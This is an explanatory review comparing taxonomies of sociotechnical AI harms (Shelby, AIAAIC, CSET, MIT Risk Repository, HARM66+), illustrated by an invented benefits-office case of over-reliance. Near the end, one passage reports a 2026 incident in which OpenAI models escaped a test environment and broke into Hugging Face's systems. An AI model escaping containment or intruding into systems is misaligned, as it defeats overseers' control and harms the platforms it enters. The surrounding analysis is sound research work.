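# Taxonomies of sociotechnical harms from AI systems

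## What a harm taxonomy classifies

A harm taxonomy names and sorts the ways AI systems hurt people, organisations and societies. Incident database maintainers use them to label records, and developers and auditors use them as lists of what to look for in a product. Dozens exist, most of them published since 2021. Some classify injuries, some classify the mistakes that led to the injuries, and some classify harms that have not happened yet.

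An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. A benefits office uses an AI system to recommend whether tenants should keep their housing support. One claimant, a cleaner on variable hours, receives four months of back pay at once. The system treats the sum as her new monthly wage and recommends stopping her support. The officer on duty has sixty claims to close that day and can see the recommendation but not her payslips, so he or she accepts it. When the claimant rings the office, staff tell her that the system made the calculation, while the company that sold the system says that the office made the decision. She finds nobody to appeal to, and two months later she owes rent.

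| Term | Meaning | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm if other conditions are met | A screen without payslips, a heavy quota and no route of appeal, all in place before the claim arrived |
| Model error | An output that is wrong by the standard of the model's task | Back pay counted as a monthly wage |
| Workflow breakdown | A failure in how people and an AI system divide, check, hand over or answer for work, whether or not the model erred | The officer accepts without checking; office and vendor each send the claimant to the other |
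| Harm | A setback to the interests of a person, group, organisation or society that has actually occurred | Lost support, rent arrears, no way to contest the decision |
| Risk | A possible harm, together with its likelihood and severity | Before launch: the chance of wrongly stopping a claim, and what that would cost a tenant |
| Incident | A recorded event in which an AI system was involved in harm | The case, once somebody enters it in a register |

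Model errors and harms can occur separately. If the system had recommended paying and the officer had mistakenly overruled it, the claimant would have lost the same money without any model error. If the officer had opened the payslips, the model error would have caused no harm.

The officer's role in the story is human oversight, which means that a person has the job of monitoring an AI system and correcting or stopping it. The office had human oversight only in the sense that a person pressed the button. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people at such checkpoints came to accept recommendations without the scrutiny they were there to provide.

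The meanings of "hazard" and "incident" vary considerably between documents. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An example in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies these definitions to a language model. The hazard is that the model writes biased text that hurts some groups more than others, and the risk is a rating of how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.

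The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "AI hazard" more broadly. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applies the term to any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. This includes near misses, and it covers the context in which a system operates as well as the model. The OECD calls an event an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and shows that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near harms as incidents. If the officer had caught the mistake, the event could therefore have counted as an incident in the database and as a hazard under the OECD definition.

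The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" determines what companies must report, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. The definition excludes near misses. If the system misreads back pay for twenty claimants, Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether that counts as one incident or twenty.

### The claim in the word "sociotechnical"

Sociotechnical harm is harm that a technical system produces together with the people, organisations and social conditions around it. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (2021) traces the idea of a sociotechnical system to labour studies in English coal mines after the Second World War. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) divides such a system into technical and social components. The technical component consists of hardware, software, data and the techniques for using them. The social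 component consists of people, their relationships, and the structures and practices they share. In the benefits case, the model and the officer's screen are technical, while the quota and the missing appeal are social.

The definition makes a substantive claim if it means that, for some harms, examining the technical part alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal whether the harm will occur or how bad it will be. Read loosely, the definition is a truism, because even a purely technical fault can have social effects. A bridge collapse caused by a bad weld has social effects, but an engineer can find the fault by examining the weld, without knowing who was driving across.

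Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year, 50 of them involve back pay, and the system misreads half of those, producing 25 wrong recommendations. If officers catch one in five, 20 claimants wrongly lose their support. If officers catch four in five, only 5 do, even though the model and its error rate are the same. Each claimant's loss also depends on the appeals process, which is even further removed from the model. Claimants lose at most a week's money if an appeal desk restores payment within a week, but without one they may lose their home.

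Correcting the model's error would have spared every claimant the loss of rent money, so a sceptic could fairly place that harm in the model. The other repair would also have prevented the loss, so asking where the harm "is" comes down to asking which part somebody should fix. The missing appeal also harms claimants whom the office refuses correctly. If they cannot get a reason from anybody, they have lost something that perfect recommendations would not give back.

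Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, hold that harms from algorithmic systems in general arise from the interplay of technical components and the distribution of power in society. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adopts the same view in a study of incidents involving children, with model capability, human interaction and the setting of use as joint sources of harm. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only some harms. If a model reproduces patients' records from its training data, testers can find the flaw by examining the model alone, although someone has to read the records before anyone is harmed.

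Shelby and colleagues also define harm a little differently, as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. This definition focuses on the person affected, but it doesn't easily cover losses that nobody notices. If the system underpays a claimant by a few pounds a month and she never finds out, she has suffered a setback to her interests but has no experience of it to report.

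In practice, the stronger claim becomes a question of where to draw the system's boundary. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) recounts that Selbst and colleagues coined the term "Framing Trap" for the failure to model the whole system in which a standard such as fairness has to hold. System safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system rather than of its parts, makes the choice of boundary explicit. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) first name the losses that matter to the people involved, then set a boundary around whatever the designers or operators can control, and define hazards relative to that boundary. They give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put fences on that roof but can do nothing about the neighbour's. Similarly, a software vendor may well have no control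 over the appeal desk, although the benefits office does. Two competent analysts can therefore identify different hazards in the same deployment.

### Units of classification

A taxonomy sorts phenomena into categories that people can tell apart and compare. Its unit of classification is the kind of thing it sorts, such as errors, harms, risks or failures of functionality. Wang and colleagues argue that these units are not interchangeable, and the benefits case supports their view.

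Three taxonomies could describe the claimant's case differently and all be correct. The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, sorts harms, so it would record the claimant's arrears as a financial loss. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, sorts technical causes. It would list a cause such as training data with too few back payments, and mark it as "known" or "potential". Wang and colleagues sort what went wrong between a system and the people dealing with it, so they would classify the unread approval.

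The categories in a harm scheme can't be matched one to one with those in a cause scheme, because one failure can lead to several harms and one kind of harm can follow from many failures. Similar percentages don't show that two categories cover the same incidents. If a harm scheme labels 40 of 100 incidents "financial loss" and a cause scheme labels 40 of the same 100 "poor training data", the two groups might share all 40 incidents or none. The totals also often count different things. A harm scheme may count three harms from one event, while a scheme that sorts risks may count passages in documents, in which case a large category shows what authors write about, not what happens most often.

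One approach that works is to code each incident twice, once for the harm and once for the main failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does this and reports which harms and failures occur together. It treats these pairs as documented associations and does not claim that one caused the other.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that one database can hold several taxonomies because they answer different questions. Conflicting definitions of "incident" do cause problems, they argue, because definitions determine legal duties and somebody must eventually reconcile them. That seems right, but a taxonomy's choice of unit still determines what a reader can learn from it. Shelby and colleagues observe that taxonomies organised around system failures often give little help in anticipating who or what will be harmed.

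### Exclusive and overlapping categories

Categories in a taxonomy can be exclusive, so that each item goes into exactly one, or overlapping, so that an item can go into several. Exclusive categories give totals that add up to 100 per cent and that an analyst can compare across years. Overlapping categories keep more detail but make the totals harder to interpret. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a database of risks taken from other people's frameworks, uses both kinds. It gives each risk a single value for who caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred, but can place the risk in more than one subject area.

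It is hard to keep harm categories from overlapping. Perset and Aranda concede that a copyright violation may fall under either the OECD's heading for rights or its heading for property. In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) present HARM66+, a list of more than 66 harm types in eleven categories, which they designed to be mutually exclusive. They tested it by removing each category in turn and checking whether some morally distinct harm no longer fit anywhere. Each removal left such a harm, which shows that no category is redundant, but the categories could still overlap.

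The benefits claimant fits at least three of the 66 types: loss of money, failure of due process, and loss of individual control. She may have suffered three separate harms, each with its own code, so that alone is not a flaw in the taxonomy. Fraud is a bigger problem because it is listed twice, under economic and corporate harm and under financial harm to individuals. A scam that empties the account of a one-person business could go under either.

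Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether any incident taxonomy can be both exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. They also note that taxonomies can become outdated. A scheme organised by technique and written before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

### Literature, incidents and scenarios

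Categories also depend on the source material. Shelby and colleagues read 172 articles and frameworks for descriptions of harm and grouped these into five themes. The method is broad, and it reproduces the field's existing vocabulary. The team searched for "allocative harm" and "representational harm", among other terms, because these two already dominated machine-learning research, and both ended up among the five themes. The coding ended in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

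Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public repositories, kept 695 in which a deployed AI agent had failed somebody who was using or encountering it, and built their categories from those incidents. Every category in such a scheme has a documented case behind it, but the scheme can miss harms that were never recorded. When the team compared 20 incidents from one repository with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. The repositories draw largely on press coverage, so they are likely to miss cases such as that of a cleaner who has nobody to appeal to and never reaches a journalist.

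Other schemes rest on anticipated scenarios. Microsoft's team for attacking its own AI systems derived a list of agent failures from threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could go wrong. Wang and colleagues cite this method as a difference between that list and their own. Khan and Prithula checked HARM66+ against the harms in sixteen works of science fiction. Only this approach can cover harms that nobody has yet suffered, but it provides no evidence about which of them recur in ordinary use.

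### Origins, and why there are so many

One source of these taxonomies is human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people left working with the machine. By these definitions, the officer who accepts recommendations without reading them is misusing the system, and the manager who set the quota of sixty may be abusing it.

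The second line of work comes from research on fairness in machine learning. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative harm, where a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, from representational harm, where it portrays a group in a way that lowers its standing. These categories classify what happens to people because of a machine, rather than what people do with it, as Parasuraman and Riley's do. The claimant's lost support is an allocative harm, but that label doesn't describe what the officer did.

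The two traditions still use the same words to mean different things. In most current lists of AI risks, "misuse" means that a malicious person uses a system to hurt others, which is nearly the opposite of a tired official trusting it too much. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, "privacy", which in some frameworks concerns models that leak their training data and in others means freedom from government surveillance.

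The MIT AI Risk Repository provides the best available count of classification frameworks. It held 43 at its launch in August 2024, and its *Repository Update* (2025) records three later additions of 13, 9 and 9. The version of the repository's paper published in March 2026 covers all 74 frameworks, which contain 1,725 risks. A framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subject headings on average, with a range from 1 to 20.

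Taxonomies have multiplied partly for good reasons. A regulator deciding what companies must report needs different categories from a designer who wants to know where an interface will fail, and a list for language models will not suit insulin pumps. They have also multiplied because there is no common starting point. Khan and Prithula found no agreed list of harms to build on, so they added their own. The true number of taxonomies is certainly higher than 74, because Slattery and colleagues left out frameworks that cover a single sector or type of risk, and everything not in English.

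## Taxonomies that sort by the harm people suffer

A coder who classifies the benefits case by outcome records what the claimant lost, not how she lost it. The coder includes the lost support, the rent arrears and the decision she could not contest, but leaves out the misread back pay, the quota of sixty and the unopened payslips. People with no technical knowledge can use these categories, which also outlast any particular technology, since a tenant can lose her home because of a recommendation from a language model or from a spreadsheet.

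### Five types of harm from 172 sources

Shelby and colleagues first searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations and looking through the output of non-profit and professional bodies, then discarded 38, which left 172. Two researchers read the sources independently and added a new code whenever they found a kind of harm they had not yet recorded.

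Merging the codes took more judgement. "Physical harm" and "physical injury" clearly belonged together. In less obvious cases, the team grouped harms by the context in which authors mentioned them, so online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent both went under harassment and violence. A term became the name of a category if it was broad enough to cover the others in its group and authors used it often. The team went through this process three times and kept the top level short because they were writing for practitioners who know little about harms. They ended with five types and twenty sub-types.

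| Type | What happens | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces an unjust ranking of social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as facts of nature | Searches for first names associated with Black people brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest" |
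| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Advertisers targeted housing adverts by race, which left minority users fewer homes to choose from |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labor; service or benefit loss | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers |
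| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or between people and institutions | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation | After a break-up, a woman's air conditioning cut out as she drove, and she learned that somebody else had connected to her car through its app |
| Societal | Systems damage society at large, often indirectly and over time | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms | Financial algorithms that failed at scale led to "flash crashes" |

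The five types combine very different numbers of codes. Representational harm combines 14, allocative harm 11 and quality-of-service harm 10, and all three already had settled names in machine-learning research. Interpersonal harm combines 66 and societal harm 68, together about four-fifths of the total. Each interpersonal sub-type therefore covers about sixteen codes on average, compared with two or three for each representational one, so practitioners get the finest detail on the harms the field had already studied most.

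The definitions of the first three types also include unequal treatment of social groups. The benefits claimant has suffered an allocative harm if low-paid workers count as a marginalised group, which seems reasonable. A well-off pensioner who lost the same sum through the same mistake would fit the definition poorly.

### Shared work in the five types

Harms that arise when people and machines do a job together appear in three places. One is "Loss of agency or control", a sub-type of interpersonal harm that covers any use or abuse of a system that reduces somebody's autonomy. The examples mostly concern people affected by a system's output, such as those whose access to basic services depends on profiling, or a user whose photo recommender showed them a picture of their dead mother during the working day. The definition could also include a professional whose judgement the system displaces,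 but no such case appears in the sub-type's description.

"Increased labor", a type of quality-of-service harm, means the extra time or effort that members of certain social groups must spend to get the same use out of a product as others. The standard example is speakers who flatten their accent so that a voice assistant will understand them. If every nurse in a hospital spends an hour a day correcting notes drafted by an AI system, the definition doesn't apply, because the burden falls on all of them equally. This is a serious omission for workplaces, where people spend much of their time checking the system's output.

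Shelby and colleagues briefly mention deskilling under macro socio-economic harms, as an example of technological unemployment alongside the devaluing of human labour. This treats it as a labour-market problem. Suppose a radiologist keeps her job and salary but gradually loses the ability to spot what the software misses. Her patients have reason to care, but the sub-type doesn't describe this loss of skill.

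These taxonomies have no category for reliance, and it is hard to see how a scheme sorted by outcome could include a proper one. If the benefits officer accepts every recommendation unread for a year, there is no harm to classify on the days when the system is right. When it is wrong, the entry is a claimant's lost money. The entry is the same when an officer overrules a correct recommendation to pay, or when a clerk types the wrong account number. The totals would show that people lost money, but not whether an officer should check recommendations more or defer to them more.

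An outcome scheme could, by contrast, list a lack of accountability alongside other harms, because having nobody to appeal to is a loss in itself, as in the benefits case. Shelby and colleagues mention it only as something that makes profiling worse, when people have too little power to contest a decision or obtain a remedy. The schemes below discuss it at greater length, which suggests that the gap comes from the literature Shelby and colleagues reviewed and not from sorting by outcome.

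### Nine types from a volunteer project

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) designed *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for the general public to use, since they thought existing taxonomies catered to practitioners and governments. The taxonomy belongs to AIAAIC, a project that keeps a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers joined a working group that met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus. The group surveyed about 50 repository users, compared earlier taxonomies, drew on human-rights charters for its first definitions and asked outside experts to comment.

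The working group then tested the draft on 39 real incidents. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations, looked for cases on which they had disagreed, and adjusted the definitions. The authors acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. This is a larger gap than it would be for a specialist scheme, because the main aim was a taxonomy that newcomers could understand.

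The nine types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Together they contain 69 specific harms, ranging from two under reputational to fifteen under societal and cultural. Unequal treatment has its own entry, "discrimination", and is no longer a condition of the other harms. The pensioner's loss would be classed as "financial/earnings loss". Annotators also mark each harm as actual if public sources state that it happened, or potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

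Abercrombie and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate type of harm. They compared their list with eight others and found autonomy in only three. Three of the four harms they place under autonomy concern identity and property: impersonation, loss of copyright, and loss of control over the commercial use of one's name or likeness. Only the fourth, loss of the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals, is close to what might happen to the benefits officer.

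The list does include "over-reliance", under psychological harm. It defines this as an "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in the accuracy or some other quality of a technology, and the listed results include addiction, anxiety, complacency, a lack of critical thinking and, oddly, "sentience". The definition may fit someone absorbed in conversations with a chatbot, but it doesn't fit an officer who has no particular faith in the system and has fifty-nine other claims to close. The list also has no entry for people who ignore a system they should have relied on.

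### When harm counts as AI harm

A car crash or a stopped payment can involve an AI system without the system having made any difference. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out a test for this on behalf of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An event is an AI harm only if it has four elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment, that experienced
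2. a harm event, which definitely happened, or a harm issue, which reasonably could happen, with
3. a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The framework leaves each organisation to define the terms for its own data, including "AI". Most excluded cases fail the third element, a direct link between the system and the harm. A direct link exists if the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. The system doesn't have to malfunction or be the only cause. Non-consensual deepfake pornography counts, for example, even though the software does what its user wants.

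Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the link with two transport accidents. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but its AI functions played no part in the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one late, so the death was an AI harm.

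In the benefits case, the claimant's lost money passes the test because the officer was accepting whatever the system recommended and would have paid the claim if it had recommended payment. If the officer had instead overruled a correct recommendation to pay, the loss would normally fail the test, because the officer would have stopped the claim whatever the system recommended. An analyst might still find a link if earlier false alarms had taught the officer to ignore the system. The test makes sense for a framework whose purpose is to learn about AI systems. It also means that a count of AI harms will include the results of over-reliance but miss most results of under-reliance.

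CSET separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. Its annotators disagreed more often about the intangible kind. In October 2020 an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football ground kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered distress.

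When CSET adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, it kept injury, financial loss and physical damage as tangible harms and chose three intangible ones: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, annotators use a separate field for human involvement to record whether the system ran without simultaneous oversight, ran while a person watched and could override it, or made suggestions that a person chose to follow. The benefits case belongs in the last group. The field shows that somebody approved the recommendation, but the code would be the same whether the officer studied the payslips or never opened them.

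The charts also show roughly how much the definition excludes. In transport, 21 of 28 annotated incidents met it, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work and 6 of 15 in education. The charts don't include reasons for the difference, but perhaps a crash leaves clearer evidence than a doubtful diagnosis or grade.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that analysts later used the framework to classify more than 200 incidents. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a tracker for the same database, builds on CSET's categories and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of thirteen. Because the tracker rates single incidents, it can't capture harms that build up over many events, and MIT gives labour displacement as an example. It can't capture deskilling either, because the radiologist lost her skill gradually. Shelby and colleagues could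 include deskilling because they coded what researchers had written, and researchers can describe trends that wouldn't appear in any incident report.

### Hard cases at the boundaries

The four schemes put the problems of shared work in quite different categories. The table's last column refers to HARM66+, the list Khan and Prithula designed to have no overlaps.

| Problem | Shelby and colleagues | Abercrombie and colleagues | Hoffmann and Frase | Khan and Prithula |
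|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly judged reliance | No category | "Over-reliance", under psychological harm | No category | No category by name |
| Lost autonomy | "Loss of agency or control", under interpersonal harm | A type of its own | No category by name | "Loss of individual control, agency, and choice", under political, legal or expressional harm |
| Lost skill | A mention under macro socio-economic harms | "Loss of creativity/critical thinking", under societal and cultural harm | No category by name | No category by name |
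| Nobody to answer for a decision | A factor that makes profiling worse | "Loss of right to due process", under human rights | At most a violation of rights | "Wrongful legal actions and due process failures", under political, legal or expressional harm |

Categories can also be hard to separate within a single taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues list alienation twice. As a representational harm, it occurs when a system ignores how a person's social group matters to what an image shows, especially where the group has suffered injustice. As a quality-of-service harm, it is the frustration or estrangement people feel when a product doesn't work for them, as when a speech recogniser fails on a Black speaker's dialect. The two are distinct in principle, but a photo app that mislabels its own user's picture could easily cause both.

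People using the same taxonomy can classify the same harm differently. In a study of image descriptions, a participant complained that image description apps got "integral parts of my identity wrong" and tended to recognise only two genders. Shelby and colleagues use the remark to illustrate denying people the opportunity to identify themselves. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) applied the same taxonomy to research on disability in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, and they use the remark to illustrate erasing social groups. Both readings are sensible, because the app denied the participant a choice by using categories that left out people like them.

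Many events also cause several harms. Hoffmann and Frase describe a risk model that led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Families lost their payments and fell into debt, which is a tangible financial loss. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families, which is intangible differential treatment. A single code would record only one of these harms. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80 per cent of the articles they reviewed.

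Multiple codes become a problem when two of them describe the same loss. Abercrombie and colleagues allow overlap, and they intend similar entries in different types to mean different things. For example, one person's declining health is a physical harm, while damage to public health is a societal one. But the benefits claimant's stopped payments fit both "benefits/entitlements loss" and "loss of social rights and access to public services". These entries are in the same type and both mention housing, so an annotator who ticks both records the same loss twice. HARM66+ has the same problem with fraud, even though Khan and Prithula classify victims on a separate list that runs from living individuals to ecosystems and democratic norms.

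### Whether a list narrows what people look for

A product team with a list of twenty harms may check for those twenty and then stop. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own taxonomy. They write that classification draws action towards some issues and away from others, and that their taxonomy may hinder a team's imagination even as it makes the team less dependent on the ideas of whoever happens to be at the "decision-making table".

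They also acknowledge that the taxonomy's sources are mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that it cites no community campaigns about AI systems. Eight of the eleven authors gave Google as an affiliation. This is relevant to how one reads the categories, though it doesn't make them wrong. Abercrombie and colleagues, by contrast, took no money from companies or governments, and argue that funding from large technology firms can bias research in the firms' favour.

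Other dangers remain even with independence, and Abercrombie and colleagues name several in their ethical statement. A short list can make a complicated event look simple. Filing an event under a general heading can make it seem ordinary, even if it was devastating for a small group. A taxonomy may also fit neither how developers build systems nor how campaigners work, in which case classifying harms leads to no other change.

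Shelby and colleagues reply that users should keep their "critical imagination", treat the taxonomy as a starting point and not use it to add up a system's total harm. This is a rather weak safeguard, because they wrote for people who know little about harms and are therefore the least able to notice what is missing. A better defence is that a team without a list has only its own experience to go on, which is probably even narrower.

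The disability review offers some evidence for that defence. Wang and colleagues started with 423 publications, kept 76, and labelled 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 patterns. All but three of the patterns fitted the existing scheme. This could mean that the scheme is close to complete, or that it shaped what the reviewers noticed, and a review of this design can't show which. The three exceptions do show that the reviewers could still find harms outside the scheme. They found no direct example of environmental harm, but the empty heading led them to suggest that the climate effects of training AI may fall disproportionately on disabled people, a possibility they might not have considered otherwise.

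Each of the new patterns sits awkwardly in a scheme sorted by outcome:

- Some users cannot verify a system's output. A blind person who uses an app to describe a picture has no independent way to check the description. As one participant put it, "I had to depend on it."
- Institutions adopt assistive technology too early or force it on people. An employer that replaces human interpreters with cheap automatic sign-language translation may meet its legal duty and leave Deaf staff worse off.
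- Systems lend authority to the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect in the person.

The first of these is a condition under which somebody uses a system, and the second is a management decision, so neither is yet an injury. When the reviewers applied an outcome scheme to accounts from people who depend on AI, they therefore had to add entries about how that dependence works. They also had trouble placing the first condition, which appears as a quality-of-service harm in the paper's introduction but under interpersonal harms in its results section. It doesn't fit the usual idea of over-reliance either, because telling people to check more carefully doesn't help if they have no means of checking.

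The review also merged two of the original categories, "increased labor" and "service or benefit loss", because both result from poor performance and differ only in severity. A disabled user, for example, either works harder to get the benefit or goes without it. Interpersonal harms were the largest group, with 61 instances, while allocative harms made up a tenth of the total. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that these proportions reflect how common each harm is in the world, since they had favoured journals and conferences that study individual users.

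In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a more recent criticism from a human rights perspective. They argue that institutions build risk taxonomies for their own purposes, and that the vocabulary then shapes which problems other people can see. They say that talk of "mitigations" and "safeguards" treats risk as a property of the model, so responsibility falls to AI companies and technical experts, and questions about rights, accountability and remedy get less attention. Their example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators described several human decisions that contributed to the incident, but treated governance as outside their scope.

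The criticism applies best to the company documents that Domino and Weedon cite, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and less well to schemes that start from what people suffer. Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, consulted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and list eleven harms to rights and liberties. On remedy, though, the critics have a point even here, because an outcome category can describe everything the benefits claimant lost without identifying who owes her an explanation or the money.

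## Taxonomies that sort by cause and by layer

Some taxonomies classify harms by what caused them rather than by what the affected person lost. Sorting by cause records who or what started the harm, which should help in deciding who is responsible for putting it right. Sorting by layer helps evaluators decide whether to look for evidence in the model, among the people using it, or in the society around them. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies a large number of risks by both cause and subject.

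### Building the repository

Slattery and colleagues found 17,288 unique records by searching academic databases in April 2024, following citations and asking experts. They screened 7,945 with ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's choices and moves promising papers up the list. They stopped when it no longer turned up relevant papers, leaving 9,343 unread. In one known failure, the team already considered four papers essential, but the program ranked one of them several thousand places down. The team reached it only after switching to a different model.

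The MIT AI Risk Repository includes 43 of the 91 documents its reviewers read in full and 31 of the 122 that people suggested later. The nine most recent additions include two taxonomies built from recorded events, one from 499 incidents involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots.

The team recorded every risk category in its original wording. One person then coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The repository excludes frameworks devoted to a single type of risk, such as a taxonomy of over-reliance alone, so a low count for over-reliance doesn't mean that few people study it.

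### Entity, intent and timing

The team started the causal taxonomy from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classified AI systems by both when and why they become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently. The team tried this scheme on a sample of risks, changed whatever didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The resulting taxonomy has three fields, and each risk gets one option in each.

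| Field | Options | Share of coded risks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A decision or action by humans; a decision or action by an AI system; other | 38%; 42%; 21% |
| Intent | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal; an unexpected outcome; other | 35%; 35%; about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment; after deployment; other | 13%; 62%; 25% |

The shares cover the 1,480 risks that had enough detail to code, and they reflect what authors write about, not how often harm occurs.

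### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject and mixes harms, such as environmental damage, with hazards, such as a model that nobody can interpret. The percentages below come from the 2025 version by Slattery and colleagues, which covered 65 frameworks and 1,612 risks.

| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 15% |
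| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 68% | 12% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 46% | 4% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 71% | 16% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 49% | 7% |
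| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% | 26% |

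The definitions of the domains allow them to overlap, but coders filed each risk under the single domain that fitted best. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) use the domains to connect MIT's list of risks with its collections of governance documents and incidents. They warn that each incident also has only one domain, even though many span several.

Joint work belongs mainly in domain 5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", as users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems" in ways that lead to dependence or inappropriate relationships and expectations. Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers "humans delegating key decisions to AI systems" and AI decisions that diminish human control. In the 2025 version, 32 per cent of frameworks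 and 4 per cent of risks fell under 5.1, compared with 33 per cent and 3 per cent under 5.2.

The definition of subdomain 5.1 centres on a user who becomes too attached to a system and suffers for it. The 2025 version gives the example of a person in a mental health crisis who turns to a chatbot for therapy and gets destructive advice. The benefits officer fits neither this definition nor Abercrombie and colleagues' entry for over-reliance well, and the mistake harms someone else. The radiologist who gradually loses her skill fits subdomain 5.2 better than she fits the outcome schemes, since the definition of 5.2 includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

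### A harm that needed both

The benefits claimant lost her money because of both the system's misreading and the officer's unchecked approval. A coder who chooses "AI" as the entity records the misreading but omits the officer's approval. Choosing "human" omits the misreading and doesn't show which person was at fault, because the same code covers the officer who accepted the recommendation, the manager who set a quota of sixty claims and the developer who chose poor training data.

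How a harm is coded could easily affect policy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements, and risks attributed to AI through technical standards. The officer would therefore take a course if the harm were attributed to a human, while the vendor would correct the model if it were attributed to AI. A regulator would have no reason under either code to ask about the quota or the screen without payslips.

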